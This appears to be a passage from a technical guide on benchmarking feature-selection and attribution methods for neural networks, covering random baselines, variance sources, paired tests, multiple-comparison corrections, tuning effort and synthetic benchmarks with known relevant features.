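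*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) ran ROAR with two baselines that ignore the model: a random ranking of pixels and a ranking by a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that detects edges. On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt a retrained model less than removing the same number of random pixels. The three methods also did no better than the edge filter. With a frozen model, any ranking would have looked successful, because removing even a random 90% of the pixels cut a frozen ImageNet model's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. Two variants, one squaring noisy gradient estimates and the other taking their variance, easily beat both baselines.

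A method's own lowest-ranked features are another useful control. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, retrained one model on the top k pixels and another on the bottom k, then subtracted the second model's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average. With ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, gradients scored below zero whenever k was under 40% of the pixels, meaning the model retrained on the lowest-ranked pixels was more accurate.

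Papers on per-input methods often omit a comparison with a fixed subset. In *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?*, Lyu, Roy and colleagues (2024) tested selection methods on search data, where a model orders documents by relevance to a query. They built G-L2X, a version of L2X that selects the same features for every document. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results on a scale up to 100. The "no features" scores come from INVASE, which selected no features on two of the datasets.

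| Dataset | Features kept | No features | L2X | G-L2X | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2008 | 4 of 46 | – | 78.7 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Web30k | 13 of 136 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 44.4 | 47.7 |
| Yahoo | 6 of 699 | 57.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

L2X can do everything that G-L2X can and also adapt to each document, but it scored lower on all three datasets. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a fixed selection generalises better to new data.

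### Placing a score between random and all features

If r is the average score of random subsets, a the score with all features and s the method's score, then

share retained = (s − r) / (a − r).

A share of 0 means the method did as well as random selection, and a share of 1 means it matched the full input. Shares can also fall below 0 or above 1.

Dividing s by a instead inflates the result. G-L2X kept 96% of the full score on Yahoo, but a ranker with no features kept 75% of it. Measured from the no-features score, G-L2X retained 85% on Yahoo and 87% on Web30k, while L2X retained 81% and 69%. Six random features would presumably score higher than none, so measuring from a proper random baseline would lower these shares further.

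When random selection scores almost as well as the full input, the share is mostly noise because its denominator, the gap between those two scores, is tiny. Hooker and colleagues trained a model on a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet image, and it reached 63.5% accuracy, 13.2 points below the full-image accuracy. With that gap, a standard error of 0.3 points in a method's score gives a standard error of about 0.02 in its share. With a gap of 0.6 points, like the one for evenly spaced pixels on ImageNet-9, the standard error of the share is 0.5, which is too large to support any ranking of methods.

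A smaller feature budget usually widens the gap between methods. Removing the selected features instead of keeping them may also make differences easier to see. When Hooker and colleagues kept each method's top pixels and retrained, all the methods scored within a narrow range, while removing those pixels separated the methods clearly. But removal measures comprehensiveness, so it can't show whether methods differ in sufficiency.

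### Where the variation comes from

A retained-performance score depends on the train-test split, the random seeds of the selector and evaluator, and the outcome of tuning. Some explanation methods, such as LIME, add their own randomness.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured such sources of variance on five prediction tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They changed each random ingredient of training 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. They also repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each search algorithm, which on average caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The common precaution of averaging over a few seeds for the initial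 weights therefore covers one of the smaller sources of variance.

Adding seeds also stops helping after a while. Suppose an experimenter tunes a method once and then trains it k times with the chosen settings. If those settings happen to suit the data split used for tuning, all k runs share the same luck. Let V be the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs. The variance of their mean is

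V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

With ρ = 0.3, five runs reduce the variance to 44% of V, and a hundred runs reduce it only to 31%. Varying more things at once reduces it further, because this lowers ρ. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, runs that varied only the initial weights were never equivalent to more than about two fully independent repetitions, however many runs they made. Runs that varied everything except the tuning were equivalent to between two and a hundred independent repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning too.

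### A paired comparison

Some test sets are harder than others, and some evaluators are better trained. If both methods face the same test set and evaluator, most of this variation cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. Each round of a paired comparison works as follows:

1. Split the data afresh into training, validation and test rows.
2. Train both selection methods with new seeds, and adjust each to the agreed size on the validation rows.
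3. Train a shared evaluator with a new seed.
4. Use it to score both methods on the same test inputs, and record the difference.

In this invented example, eight rounds gave the following accuracies.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 81.2 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Method B | 79.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
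| Difference | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.67, so their mean has a standard error of 0.67/√8 = 0.24. For eight values, a 95% interval extends 2.365 standard errors either side of the mean, which gives 0.5 to 1.7 points. Treating the two rows as separate samples instead of pairs would give an interval of −0.2 to 2.4, which includes zero and so would not show a difference between the methods.

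The narrow interval understates the uncertainty because the eight splits come from one dataset and share many rows. A standard correction replaces the 1/8 in the variance of the mean with 1/8 plus the ratio of test rows to training rows. If that ratio is one quarter, the standard error rises to 0.67 × √0.375 = 0.41, and the interval becomes 0.1 to 2.1 points, which still favors method A but barely excludes zero.

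Scoring each selector with three evaluators takes little extra work and reduces evaluator noise. The experimenter should average the three scores within a round before calculating the interval, because 24 scores from eight selectors are not 24 independent results.

When only one trained copy of each method exists, the experimenter can pair results only by input. Suppose that, of 1,000 test inputs, the evaluator gets 65 right only with A's selection and 35 right only with B's. A leads by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(65 + 35)/1,000, or 1 point, so the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. The other 900 inputs contribute almost nothing to the standard error. This interval applies only to these two trained selectors, and training with a new seed might produce a larger or smaller difference.

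A difference can be too small to matter even when its interval excludes zero. Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that A beats B in a single paired run. They call A better if the lower end of the interval for this probability is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. In simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and reported an improvement in about 5% of cases where there was none. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and gave false alarms in about 10%. The rule measures how consistently A beats B, so A can pass it with a small lead. Method A won all eight rounds above by an average of 1.1 points, and only the user can judge whether that is enough to matter.

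### Correcting for many methods and budgets

Five methods form ten pairs, and testing each pair at five budgets makes 50 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce 2.5 false winners on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each must reach p < 0.001. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It protects against false winners as well as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer real ones.

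Method A's lead has a p-value of about 0.03 after the correction for shared rows. That is significant if this is the only comparison, but not if it is one of 50, or even one of four, where the limit is 0.0125. An experimenter should therefore name the main comparison and its budget before seeing any results, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory. Choosing the budget afterwards is especially tempting when the methods' curves cross.

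Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of rounds a study needs. With five rounds, a mean difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be significant in a single comparison, but 8.6 if it is one of 50 comparisons. With eight rounds, the threshold for 50 comparisons falls to 5.4. Lyu and colleagues used five seeds, paired tests and a Bonferroni correction, so a nonsignificant result in their study is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

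### Equal trials are not equal tuning

A method with more hyperparameters needs more trials to find good settings. Suppose a setting is good only if each hyperparameter falls in the best fifth of its range, and the experimenter draws 30 settings at random.

| Hyperparameters that matter | Chance that at least one of 30 trials is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 8 | less than 0.01% |

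Only hyperparameters that affect the result change random search's chance of success. If two out of eight do, random search still succeeds 71% of the time. The object-localization study gave each method 30 trials, but these may therefore have helped some methods more than others.

A trial may also take a minute for one method and a day for another. A method without a size setting may need most of its trials to find a λ that meets the feature budget, whereas a top-k method can use all of them to improve accuracy. Inventors have usually also tuned their own method for months before the official search starts, in trials that nobody counts.

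A curve of performance against tuning effort shows more than a single best result. To plot it, the experimenter calculates the best validation score that n random trials would produce on average, for each number of trials n. Suppose five trials of method A gave 78, 79, 80, 80 and 81, and five of method B gave 60, 66, 74, 81 and 85. For n = 2, there are ten pairs of B's trials. The better score is 85 in four pairs, 81 in three, 74 in two and 66 in one, so the average is 79.7.

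| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Method B | 73.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 85.0 |

A is better for a user who can run only one or two trials, and B is better from three onwards. A paper that reported only 85 against 81 would mislead the first user. A real curve needs many more than five trials, and its horizontal axis should show computing hours if the methods take different amounts of computing time per trial. The final comparison should still use test scores.

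Bouthillier and colleagues list recommender systems, metric learning and neural-network pruning as fields where conclusions changed once comparisons were properly controlled. Pruning removes weights from a network rather than features from its input, and a 2020 survey by Blalock and colleagues found that pruning papers seldom compared methods at the same operating points. More recent studies of feature selection control more, but unevenly. Lyu and colleagues ran an extensive grid search for the methods that have no size setting, but some of them still selected very different numbers of features from the other methods. On Web30k, one kept 72 features and another kept 8.

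### Near-copies and unstable selections

When two columns are almost identical, retained performance can't show which one mattered. Suppose a target is the sum of a column x₁ and independent noise of the same variance, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. Then x₁ alone explains 50% of the target's variance, and x₂ alone explains 49%. If one method selects x₁ and another selects x₂, they have no feature in common, but most experimenters would report a tie.

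A clear win doesn't show that a method found the true features. Let the target be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and let x₃ be the same sum plus noise of variance 0.2. If each method can select only one feature, a method that selects x₃ explains 91% of the variance and beats a method that selects x₁ or x₂, which explains 50%, even though x₃ is not one of the true causes.

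*The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) compared LIME, SHAP and MDA on a synthetic classification table with ten informative columns, ten redundant columns that combined the informative ones, and 20 columns of noise. MDA shuffles one column at a time and measures how far a random forest's accuracy falls. Over 100 repetitions, LIME ranked the same redundant column first every time, SHAP ranked a different redundant column first about 80 times, and MDA most often ranked an informative column first. New forests trained on each method's selection had accuracies of 80.5% to 82.0%. The difference between the highest and lowest accuracy was three rows in a test set of 200.

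Man and Chan measured stability by how much the ranks of a method's top features vary between repetitions. LIME and SHAP were more stable than MDA. Averaging more repetitions made all three more stable, but on three of four datasets the rankings still varied after averaging 1,000 repetitions. Greater stability didn't lead to better predictions on those three datasets. Stability also doesn't imply correctness, since a method that always ranked columns alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

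A comparison should therefore report how much the selections overlap as well as how they score. Two random selections of k columns out of p share k²/p columns on average, so two sets of ten out of 40 share 2.5 by chance. When some columns are near-copies of each other, the raw overlap understates the agreement, because swapping one copy for another counts as a disagreement. Grouping strongly correlated columns first and counting the groups that both selections include avoids this.

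Neighbouring pixels are near-copies too, which affects removal tests. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained CIFAR-10 models kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed, when DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation was used to choose the pixels. As with the shop's duplicated colour column, this doesn't show that the removed pixels were useless. Grad-CAM did much better, and smoothing the scores of the paper's own method brought it level with Grad-CAM. A smooth ranking removes a pixel together with its neighbours, so it can score better on this test without locating the object any better. A fair control would be to also test every method with smoothed scores.

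The search data in Lyu and colleagues' study were highly redundant as well. TabNet, which chooses features for each document, used about 8 of the 136 features on Web30k and scored 49.2, compared with 47.7 for a standard network that used all of them. On Yahoo it used about 6 of 699 and scored 77.7, compared with 76.9. TabNet's different architecture may partly explain its higher scores, but many different small subsets can probably support good rankings on such data, so a high score is weak evidence for any particular subset.

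### Tests with known relevant features

An experimenter who generates the data knows which features are relevant, and can score a method without an evaluator by counting how many of them it selects. The count of irrelevant features it selects matters too, because a method that selects everything finds every relevant feature. *Sparse Regression* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2020) used both counts to compare five methods. As the sample grew, limiting the number of features directly came closest to selecting all the relevant features and no others. *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design* (Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard, 2021) found that when columns were correlated, every method tested missed fewer relevant features only by selecting more irrelevant ones.

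Passemiers, Folco and colleagues tested about 20 methods in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024). Their tables had 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 columns, of which a few were relevant and the rest were decoys, meaning random columns unrelated to the label. In the RING dataset, the label is positive when two columns, read as coordinates, give a point on a ring. In XOR, it is positive when exactly one of two columns exceeds 0.5, so neither column alone helps predict the label. Two larger datasets combine these rules, and one of them adds a noisy sum of two more columns.

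Passemiers and colleagues shuffled the benchmark's columns so that no method could gain by favouring the first ones. Their earlier preprint, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), explains that all columns also have the same variance, so a method can't recognise the relevant ones by their spread.

If there are p relevant columns, a method's score is the percentage of them that it ranks in its top p. The table below averages this score over the different numbers of decoys. Its last row is the average score a random ranking would get, calculated from the sizes of the data tables. That average is well above zero because the smallest data tables have few or no decoys.

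| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| mRMR | 100.0% | 11.4% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Gradients | 31.8% | 57.6% | 34.6% | 53.9% |
| FSNet | 20.5% | 18.2% | 21.2% | 25.3% |
| Random ranking | 18.2% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

FSNet, a neural network built to select features, was barely distinguishable from a random ranking. mRMR was perfect on RING but worse than random on XOR, because it scores each column's relevance separately. Random forests have a milder form of the same problem, since splitting on one XOR column leaves the classes as mixed as before. A fifth dataset contained seven columns that cause the label and others that only correlate with it. The best method, TreeSHAP, placed two of the seven causes in its top seven.

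The ranking changed on 11 real datasets, where Passemiers and colleagues measured how much performance the selected features retained. Random forests still came first and LassoNet second, but mRMR fell to third from last. This was partly because a method got the lowest rank whenever it ran for more than three days, as mRMR did on two datasets. Many of the other scores were nearly tied. On the handwritten digits, where each method kept half of the pixels, every method that finished scored between 0.992 and 0.997. The evaluator was a random forest, which may have favoured the features that random forests select.

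Synthetic tables can't show which of these rankings will hold on a new real dataset. The decoys in the first four datasets are independent of everything else, while real columns come in correlated groups, and few real labels follow a ring or an exact XOR. Tuning is also a concern because the random forests used almost entirely default settings and the neural networks shared one configuration. Passemiers and colleagues ran a 12-hour tuning search for each dataset to check this, but the network's AUROC on RING was still only 0.570.

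That low AUROC is a problem when scoring methods that explain a model. If a network has not learned the ring, its predictions don't depend on the two relevant columns in any useful way. A gradient that gives those columns little weight may then describe the network correctly, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. The experimenter therefore has to confirm that a model uses the known features before scoring explanations of it against them.

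Shah and colleagues tested gradients on BlockMNIST, whose images each contain a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks were using the digit. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients can highlight places where the digit appears in other images. They could identify this error only because they knew which block mattered in each image.
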